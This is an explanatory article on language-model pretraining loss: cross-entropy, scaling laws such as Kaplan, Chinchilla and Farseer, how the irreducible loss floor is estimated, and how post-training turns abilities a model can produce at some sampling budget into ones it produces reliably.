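# The Floor of Pretraining Loss, and How Post-Training Decides Which Pretrained Abilities a Language Model Shows Reliably

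## What are pretraining loss, a pretrained prior and post-training?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. In this stage, developers train the model on example answers, on judgements of which answers are better, and on its own attempts at problems that a program can mark. This turns a predictor of documents into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or declines a request.

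### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each often a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network receives it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the larger of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At each position in a text, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

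The standard measure of prediction error is cross-entropy. For each token, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, drop the minus sign, and average over the N tokens of the text:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The unit is the nat. A token that the model gives probability 1 has a loss of 0 nats, and a token that it gives probability 1/1000 has a loss of 6.9 nats. Pretraining loss is this average on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power L.

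A tokenizer might split the text "Snow is white" into "Snow", " is" and " white", attaching each space to the word after it. Suppose a model gives "Snow" a probability of 1/1024 as the first token, " is" a probability of 1/8 after "Snow", and " white" a probability of 1/4 after "Snow is". The losses on the three tokens are 6.93, 2.08 and 1.39 nats, which add up to 10.40. The average loss is 3.47 nats per token, and the perplexity is 32. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32 tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have the same loss. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss is 5 bits per token. The text has 3 tokens and 13 bytes (a plain English character takes one byte), so the loss is 5 × 3/13 ≈ 1.15 bits per byte.

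Researchers convert to bits per byte because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which makes losses per token hard to compare. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts its losses for this reason. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of mostly English text, reports 0.29335 tokens per byte with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On that collection, the smallest GPT-2 scored 1.23 bits per byte and the largest GPT-3 scored 0.72, or about 1.7 nats per token. The same GPT-3 scored 0.56 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 2.02 on a set of mathematics problems, so a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on.

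Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token the same probability. Their loss is ln V nats per token, where V is the vocabulary size, so smaller vocabularies have lower loss per token. Measured per byte, vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens had the lowest loss on English web text, although none of these models had learned anything. Comparisons are safest between models that share a tokenizer and a test text.

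OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy, on the company's own code. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. It has a floor above zero because the next token of real text is not fully predictable, and OpenAI does not know how high that floor is.

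### Many continuations at different probabilities

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. The probability it assigns to a continuation is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. The probabilities of all possible continuations form the pretrained prior, the starting point for post-training. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so two runs from the same prompt can produce quite different text.

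Suppose the prompt is a school algebra problem. On the web, such a problem could be followed by a correct solution, a common sign error, or a refusal to do someone else's homework. A base model might give correct solutions a total probability of 20%, the sign error 50% and refusals 2%, with the rest going to text that doesn't address the problem. It makes little sense to call any one of these the model's real answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to contain information about the misconception, but they don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its replies on the subject.

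*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about character, using the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A human player picks an object and then answers questions about it. A dialogue model can play without ever picking an object, since each answer just rules out some objects and leaves a set of candidates. The paper likewise treats the role the model plays as a set of possible roles that the conversation narrows.

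The prompt causes much of this narrowing. A comment under the forum post *base llms refuse too* describes an informal check on Pythia 12B, a base model pretrained on the Pile. With a bare template marking user and assistant turns, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. Adding a sentence about a helpful and polite assistant, without changing the weights, raised this to 100%, though the refusals were often inept.

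### The stages after pretraining

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, in which the model continues next-token prediction on selected data. The term has no agreed definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) mentions a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a stage shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning that mixes specialised text, such as code, mathematics and instructions with answers, into general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training. The team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the models for post-training. A mid-trained model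 still counts as a base model, so in any comparison of a model before and after post-training, some of what the base model seems to have learned from general web text may come from carefully chosen mid-training examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps nearly the same objective as pretraining but changes the data. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the network to predict each answer token by token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the two objectives and shows that SFT differs only in counting just the response tokens, given the prompt. Each update makes the demonstrated answer more probable and, because probabilities must sum to one, other answers less probable overall. The same weights serve every prompt, so the update also affects answers to prompts outside the data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,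 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. SFT has since grown. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 330 billion tokens during SFT, about 2% of the 17 trillion in its pretraining and mid-training combined.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank outputs for 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. The language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more probable. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. DPO, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model.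 It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes larger updates when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Both methods keep the model near its starting point with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this penalty, the optimal model's distribution is the starting distribution reweighted by reward.

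In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave a reward of 10 for an answer that the program found correct and 0 for any other, again with a KL penalty. About 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. In the recipe for the open model OLMo 2 that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the update depends on how each attempt scored relative to the others in its group. The update makes the token choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. RLVR trains the model only on its own attempts and their scores, whereas in SFT a person or a stronger model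 can write an answer that the model would never have found itself.

### What a model can produce and what it produces reliably

Since every draw can come out differently, a single attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

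pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this measure on Codex, a GPT model further trained on code. The paper shows three problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the formula, ten attempts at the second problem include a correct one 84% of the time, and a hundred attempts at the third do so 39% of the time. Codex solved 28.8% of the full test's 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The problems must have differed a great deal in difficulty, because if Codex had a 0.288 chance of solving each one per attempt, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them.

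Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct. Chen and colleagues use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the share of all possible sets of k samples, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. Putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula underestimates pass@k on average. With one success in 200 samples and k = 100, it gives 0.39, while Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.50. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k samples. Pass@k also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

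A high pass@k can overstate a model's ability. Blind guessing on questions with four options reaches 99% at k = 16. Correct attempts are also useful only if there is a way to pick them out. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used unit tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% when they chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Most of the gain from repeated sampling therefore depended on having the tests.

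We can measure whether a model can produce a behaviour within some sampling budget, and whether it does so reliably on the first try. We have to specify the budget because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string, so with unlimited samples nearly everything would count as possible. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for what a model can practically produce within finite budgets. Post-training does not always close the gap between what a model can produce and what it produces reliably. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one sample per issue and 56% with 250.

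### The thesis

The thesis to test is that pretraining determines what a model can produce at some sampling budget, and that post-training determines what it produces reliably on the first try. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an early version of this thesis, saying that training on human feedback "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had and can teach little that is new because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model after human-feedback training averaged 74.0%. Some exam scores changed more than the average did. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The average also excludes free-form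 answers, which are harder to compare fairly.

The argument from small budgets has since weakened. Post-training took about nine of the roughly 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, though some of that time went on repeated runs to choose settings. OpenAI still held the thesis in November 2026, when it separated the creation of an AI in pretraining from the "targeted elicitation" that follows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a related view of character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant.

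The thesis would be weakened if a post-trained model solved problems that its base model could not solve in any feasible number of samples. Li and Liu call this capability creation, and they call it elicitation when post-training only makes a behaviour already within the base model's reach more frequent. A higher score on the first try could result from either. They think the training method doesn't determine which has occurred, because SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add behaviour that the base model would not have produced, and reinforcement learning under a tight KL penalty may only reweight existing behaviour.

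## Why does pretraining loss level off above zero?

The text before a token often doesn't determine it, so even a perfect language model would have a pretraining loss above zero. Many documents contain the words "My sister's name is", followed by different names. A perfect model would give each name the probability with which it follows those words in real text. Its loss at that point would still be well above zero, because no single name is certain. The perfect model's average loss is the entropy of the text.

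### Entropy plus divergence

Let P(x) be the true probability of a text x, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected cross-entropy, summed over all possible texts, is

L = Σ P(x) ln [1/Q(x)]

Since 1/Q(x) equals 1/P(x) times P(x)/Q(x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the expression splits in two:

L = Σ P(x) ln [1/P(x)] + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

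H(P) is the entropy of the data distribution, and it does not depend on Q. KL(P‖Q) is the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, or the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, and setting z = Q(x)/P(x) and averaging over P gives −KL ≤ Σ Q(x) − Σ P(x) ≤ 0. The divergence is zero only when Q and P are the same. Training changes the model's weights, which affect only Q, so it can shrink the divergence but not the entropy.

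Suppose three tokens can follow some context, with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 1.04 nats. A model that gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 has an expected loss of 1.21 nats. Perfect training would remove the difference of 0.17 nats, leaving a loss of 1.04 nats.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution at each position in a text. The expected loss on a token equals its entropy given the n tokens before it, plus the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. All of this applies to expected loss on fresh text. A measured loss can fall below the entropy if the training data included test passages, because the model can reproduce them from memory.

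### Power laws without a floor

The first widely used formulas for the loss of language models had no floor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate power law for each resource that could limit the loss:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for N parameters

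L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D training tokens

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute C, used as efficiently as possible

Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Under the first formula, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, however low the loss already is. The loss in each formula approaches zero as its input grows without limit. They saw no sign of levelling off in their data but wrote that the trends must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy.

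They also noticed that their formulas contradict each other at large scale. Their most efficient recipe used most of any extra compute for a larger model, so the amount of training data grew only as C^0.26. When data is the limit, the loss falls as D^−0.095, which under this recipe is roughly C^−0.03. The compute formula predicts a faster fall, C^−0.05, so with enough compute it gives a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two predictions cross at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, where the loss is about 1.7 nats per token.

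The simplest interpretation is that the formulas fail at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. They called the numbers highly uncertain because small changes in the exponents move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction.

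A thought experiment shows why it is useful to subtract the floor from the loss. If someone appended random tokens to every training passage, the loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove. The distance from that constant would then measure progress better than the loss itself.

### Fitting the floor in images, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put the constant into the formula:

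L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is model size, compute or data. They called L∞ the irreducible loss and the remaining term the reducible loss, and proposed that these estimate the entropy and the KL divergence, respectively. They state that this assumes a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can match the data distribution exactly with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute.

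"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" found its best evidence for a floor in photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, which a model predicts one colour value at a time. The fit against model size gave a floor of 3.12 nats per token, and the fit against compute gave 3.13. That is about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The loss above the floor kept following a power law even when it was much smaller than the floor itself. For language, the published results for GPT-3 and its smaller relatives did not yield a meaningful estimate of the entropy, and a power law with no constant term for a floor still described the losses.

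Their mathematics results are a reason not to treat every fitted constant as an entropy. The models predicted the answers to generated problems, and a problem in algebra or arithmetic determines its answer, so the entropy should be close to zero. But on problems harder than those in training, the fitted loss leveled off at 0.28 nats as model size grew and at 0.14 nats as compute grew. A likely reason is that the test problems came from a different distribution than the training problems, so even unlimited training may not make Q match the test problems' P.

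### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a floor for language. They used the final losses of several hundred training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, and a formula that includes model size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of the ideal predictor, which the paper identifies with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the additional loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training for a limited number of steps on a sample of D tokens. The sum A/N^α + B/D^β therefore estimates the KL divergence. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about 1/2, but the fitted exponents are smaller, so extra parameters and data reduce the loss more slowly than the theory suggests. The published constants are E = 1.69,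 A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,870 ≈ 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,520 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

About 87% of this loss is floor. The same calculation works for other combinations of size and data:

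| Parameters | Training tokens | Floor | From limited size | From limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1.98 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

The middle row uses the same compute as Chinchilla and is close to Gopher, an earlier and larger model from the same group. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, as the formula predicts, although Hoffmann and colleagues caution that leaked test text may have helped Chinchilla because it had more training data. The last row uses a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, which halves the reducible loss but lowers the total by only about 6%.

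Within the range that researchers had tested, formulas with and without a floor predicted almost the same loss. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* writes Kaplan's law, which has no floor, and Chinchilla's, which has one, as functions of compute alone. At 10²⁰ operations, Kaplan's law gives a loss of 2.64 and Chinchilla's gives 2.61. At 10³⁰ operations, they give 0.83 and 1.72. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokenizers, but a forecast that far beyond the tested range depends almost entirely on the constant that sets the floor.

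The Chinchilla results also undercut Kaplan's conjecture. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow about as fast as model size, roughly as C^0.5. Under Kaplan's data formula, the loss would then fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as under the compute formula, and the crossing would move very far away. Kaplan's estimate of 1.7 nats came largely from a training recipe that used too little data, so its closeness to Hoffmann's 1.69 is weak support for either number. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, obtained 1.82 when they refitted the law to data reconstructed from Hoffmann's plots.

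### What the floor is relative to

The floor depends first on the collection of text, since language has no single entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their loss formula on MassiveText, a mixture of web pages, books, news and code. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to C4, a filtered collection of web pages, which gives a floor of about 1.87. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.03 on Ubuntu users' chat logs. These figures include some reducible loss, so they are only upper limits on the entropy of each kind of text, but a gap that wide probably reflects real differences in predictability.

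Like any loss per token, the floor also depends on the tokenizer. If a reversible tokenizer split the same text into half as many tokens, a floor of 1.69 nats per token would become 3.38, but the total entropy would stay the same. Encodings that discard information change the total as well. Henighan and colleagues compressed 64 × 64 photographs into codes of two sizes, and the fitted floor was 1,047 nats per image with the coarser code and 3,246 with the finer one.

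Less obviously, the floor also depends on what the model can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret seed into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from enough of the string and predict the rest with no loss. But the digits look random to any observer with a realistic amount of computing time (assuming, as cryptographers do, that such generators exist). Finzi and colleagues therefore define a time-bounded entropy, which treats whatever the observer cannot feasibly predict as random.

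Ordinary documents contain a little text that is determined by what comes before it but is too hard to compute. If a document prints the product of two very large primes and then the primes, the product determines the primes, but no practical model could predict them. The loss of a family of models can then level off above the true entropy, and a fitted E would include the difference. Nobody has shown how large this difference is for ordinary text. It may be small, since most sentences don't depend on hard computations, but the identity alone doesn't rule out a large one.

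### How longer context lowers the floor

The entropy of a token depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor can use. The entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, Hₙ, never rises as n grows, because extra information cannot make a perfect predictor worse on average. A model that reads only a hundred tokens back therefore has a higher floor than one that reads a hundred thousand, even on the same text with the same tokenizer.

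Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts. He thought the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated this guessing game with four language models. On C4, the loss per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau. On poetry, the loss was higher and did seem to level off.

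A model's loss is only an upper limit on the entropy, so a falling loss could reflect the models rather than the text. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also counted pairs of characters without using a model, and found weak but significant correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. Their results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though the decline is much slower than earlier data had suggested. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) suggests that the decline is slow because earlier text helps a predictor infer hidden variables that govern the whole document, and this inference keeps improving as the document goes on.

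Cagnetta and colleagues connect context length to the rate at which loss falls with more training data. They start from two measurable facts about a collection of text. The entropy falls towards its limit H∞ as a power of context length, and the correlation between two tokens weakens as a power of the distance n between them:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−γ and correlation ∝ n^−κ

With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only once the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, so the usable context n* grows as D^(1/2κ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that range, its loss is close to the entropy at n*. Substituting n* into the first relation gives

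L(D) − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/2κ)

For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, the team measured γ = 0.34 and κ = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.19. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.27 and κ = 0.94, which predicts 0.14. Both predictions matched the slopes they saw when training small models from scratch. For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to H∞.

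This account of the data term is better founded than a curve fit because it derives the exponent from the text rather than from the losses it is meant to predict. However, the exponent is not fully independent of model losses, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible and the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models at short contexts. The usable context in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, far less than current models read. The theory predicts how fast the loss approaches H∞, but not the value of H∞.

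### The part of the floor that context can remove

If earlier text can lower the floor, so can other information that the model was never given. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses this to divide the floor in two. Let X be the input, Y the text to predict, and H(Y|X) the entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Some of the missing information exists and somebody could supply it, such as the rest of a codebase, a patient's test results or a fact in a database. Majumdar calls this resolvable context, Cᵣ. The rest, Cᵤ, consists of matters of taste or judgement that have no fixed value to look up. By the chain rule of information theory,

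H(Y|X) = I(Cᵣ; Y | X) + I(Cᵤ; Y | X, Cᵣ)

where I(A; B | X) is the amount by which learning A reduces the entropy of B when X is already known. Averaged over all the tasks in the training data, the first term is the resolvable floor and the second is the subjective floor. The equation is exact only if X, Cᵣ and Cᵤ together determine Y, so Cᵤ has to absorb any pure chance in the choice of words.

Suppose a programmer is about to name a variable, and eight names are equally likely given the code so far. The entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A larger model trained on more text could learn the eight probabilities exactly, but its average loss would still be 2.08 nats. Putting the project's style guide into the prompt would rule out six of the names and lower the floor to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The 1.39 nats removed are the resolvable part of the floor, and the remaining 0.69 come from the programmer's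 arbitrary choice between the last two names. Majumdar proves that, in general, added context can lower the floor by at most its resolvable part.

A high floor in this sense need not limit how often a model is right. Many programs meet the same specification while differing in names and layout, so the entropy of the tokens stays above zero even when a model could pass every test. Majumdar therefore thinks a model could in principle perform a fully specified coding task with perfect reliability, but he argues that some of the uncertainty in creative writing and open-ended advice is permanent. He illustrates this by comparing the best benchmark scores across types of task. Where the top models' scores have converged, they are near full marks in mathematics but mostly well below that in writing. This fits the theory, though writing scores may also be lower because graders disagree or prefer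 one style.

Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the underlying quantities directly, and the two floors are hard to separate for pretraining text. An author's choice of word may be a matter of taste, but a model given the author's other books would predict it better. How much of the floor counts as subjective therefore depends on how much context counts as obtainable. If the entropy per character does fall towards zero in very long texts, more context would resolve most of the uncertainty that a model faces with a short one.

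## How well is the height of the floor known?

Researchers estimate the floor by training models of different sizes, fitting a curve to their losses, and calculating the value that the curve approaches. That value lies below every loss in the data, so any estimate of the floor is an extrapolation.

A small error in a measured loss can become a much larger error in the floor. Suppose a team trains very large models on 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens, and the loss follows E + B/D^β. Each tenfold increase in data then shrinks the reducible loss by the same factor, so the three losses satisfy

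(L₂ − E)² = (L₁ − E)(L₃ − E)

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

Losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20 give a floor of 1.75 and an exponent β of 0.22. If the last loss were 2.21, the floor would be 1.81 and the exponent 0.24. If it were 2.19, they would be 1.68 and 0.21. An error of 0.01 in the last loss therefore moves the floor by about 0.06. The floor and the exponent rise together because a curve with less distance left to fall must be approaching its limit faster. More training runs average out random errors, but they don't help if the formula is wrong outside the range of the data.

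### Two fits to the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, worked from a published chart of the Chinchilla runs. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour, to within about 0.01 nats. This gave them 245 runs. They dropped five with unusually high losses and very little data for their size, and fitted Hoffmann's formula to the other 240:

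L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard errors are 0.02 for each exponent, 125 for the coefficient 482, and 1,293 for the coefficient 2,085. The new floor differs from Hoffmann's 1.69 with a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.87 for the floor.

There are good reasons to prefer the new constants. Hoffmann's constants miss the reconstructed losses by 0.05 nats on average, several times the error from reading the chart. They also imply that compute is best used with about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with how Chinchilla was trained. However, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the original chart would carry over into their data. Their interval also leaves out the effect of their own choices,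 such as dropping five runs. Including those runs raises the floor to 1.89, which is outside the interval.

Both formulas give nearly the same loss for the Chinchilla model itself:

| Fit | Floor | From limited size | From limited data | Reducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

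The totals differ by less than 2%, but the reducible loss is more than 50% larger in the first fit than in the second. Almost all of that difference is in the estimated loss from Chinchilla's limited training data. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data would have a loss of 1.81 under the first fit and 1.89 under the second. The first fit's prediction is slightly below the second fit's floor, so one such run on the same text could have ruled out one of the fits.

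### Leaving out the floor

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show how much the exponent depends on the floor. They fitted loss against model size, with and without a constant for the floor, using six of the Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. A power law with no floor has to fall slowly to match losses that are levelling off, so its exponent comes out too small. Barkeshli and colleagues expect the same thing happened with the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan's team reported for language.

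They also question the Chinchilla formula's use of the same data exponent for models of every size. When they fitted the Chinchilla runs separately at each model size, the exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and the mean squared error fell by a factor of six. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the separate fits have many more adjustable constants. But two methods with no fixed formula also predicted held-out runs better, with nearly half the error. If the exponent changes with model size, an estimate of the floor that assumes a fixed exponent could be wrong by more than its statistical error.

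The floor also depends on the kind of network. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 100 tokens of context on educational web pages, and the Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 2.80. This floor is for shallow networks with short contexts, given unlimited width and data. Deeper networks with more context could go below it.

### A floor near zero for code

The Farseer law is more flexible than the Chinchilla formula and lets the data exponent change with model size. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219, and Farseer gave one of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Within the range of the data, they fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer.

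Farseer did better on larger training runs. Luo and colleagues trained three more models, each with about twice the compute of the largest run used for fitting. The best of them had a loss of 0.2538. Farseer had predicted 0.2535, and the Chinchilla formula 0.2623. This is good evidence that the Chinchilla formula is too rigid for code, but it says much less about the floor, because a loss of 0.25 is still a long way from zero. In the fitted Farseer law, the loss that remains with unlimited data is

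exp(−0.0047 N^0.239 − 0.8188)

This term falls toward zero as N grows, but it is still about 0.18 at 3.8 billion parameters. With a trillion parameters and 10¹⁵ tokens, the full law predicts a loss of about 0.07, less than a third of the best loss in the study. The training collection held about 0.9 trillion tokens, so testing that prediction would take roughly a thousand times as much code.

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a floor near zero. Almost any passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite collection, so it has just one continuation there, and the entropy of the next token is zero. A model with a long enough context could therefore predict every token.

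The same argument would apply to coin flips. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 flips, so a record of a trillion fair flips almost certainly never repeats one. Each sequence in the record therefore has only one continuation, but the next new flip still has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model could memorise the whole record and predict new flips no better than before. The losses in the code study come from a private codebase that the team checked for overlap with the training data, so memorising the training collection could not bring them to zero either. The argument also relies on a finite collection, while the floor is defined for unlimited data, where passages do recur with different continuations.

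Scheibner's team found that longer contexts make fresh text more predictable, which is a better reason to expect a low floor. Code could have a very low entropy given enough context, but the Farseer fit doesn't establish that it does.

### Estimates from current models

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) needed a floor to measure how much of the reducible loss an ensemble removes by averaging the predictions of several models. For models that read 512 bytes of context, they used a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of public models. The best public model they tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the working floor is right, only about 7% of that model's loss was reducible.

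Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a second estimate of the floor from web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They fitted one shared floor to 28 groups of models from five families. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte, and anything from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had reached a loss of 0.334 on the same pages. The floor can't be higher than a loss a model has achieved on fresh text, so they lowered the top of the range to 0.334. Within the remaining range, that model's reducible loss could be anything from zero to 22% of its total loss.

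A fitted floor can be too high. One analysis used an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte for the floor on C4, but GLM-4.5-Base reached a loss of 0.417 on C4 text and DeepSeek-V3-Base reached 0.430. The estimate was too high unless these models had trained on some of the C4 pages, which is possible because the pages date from 2019.

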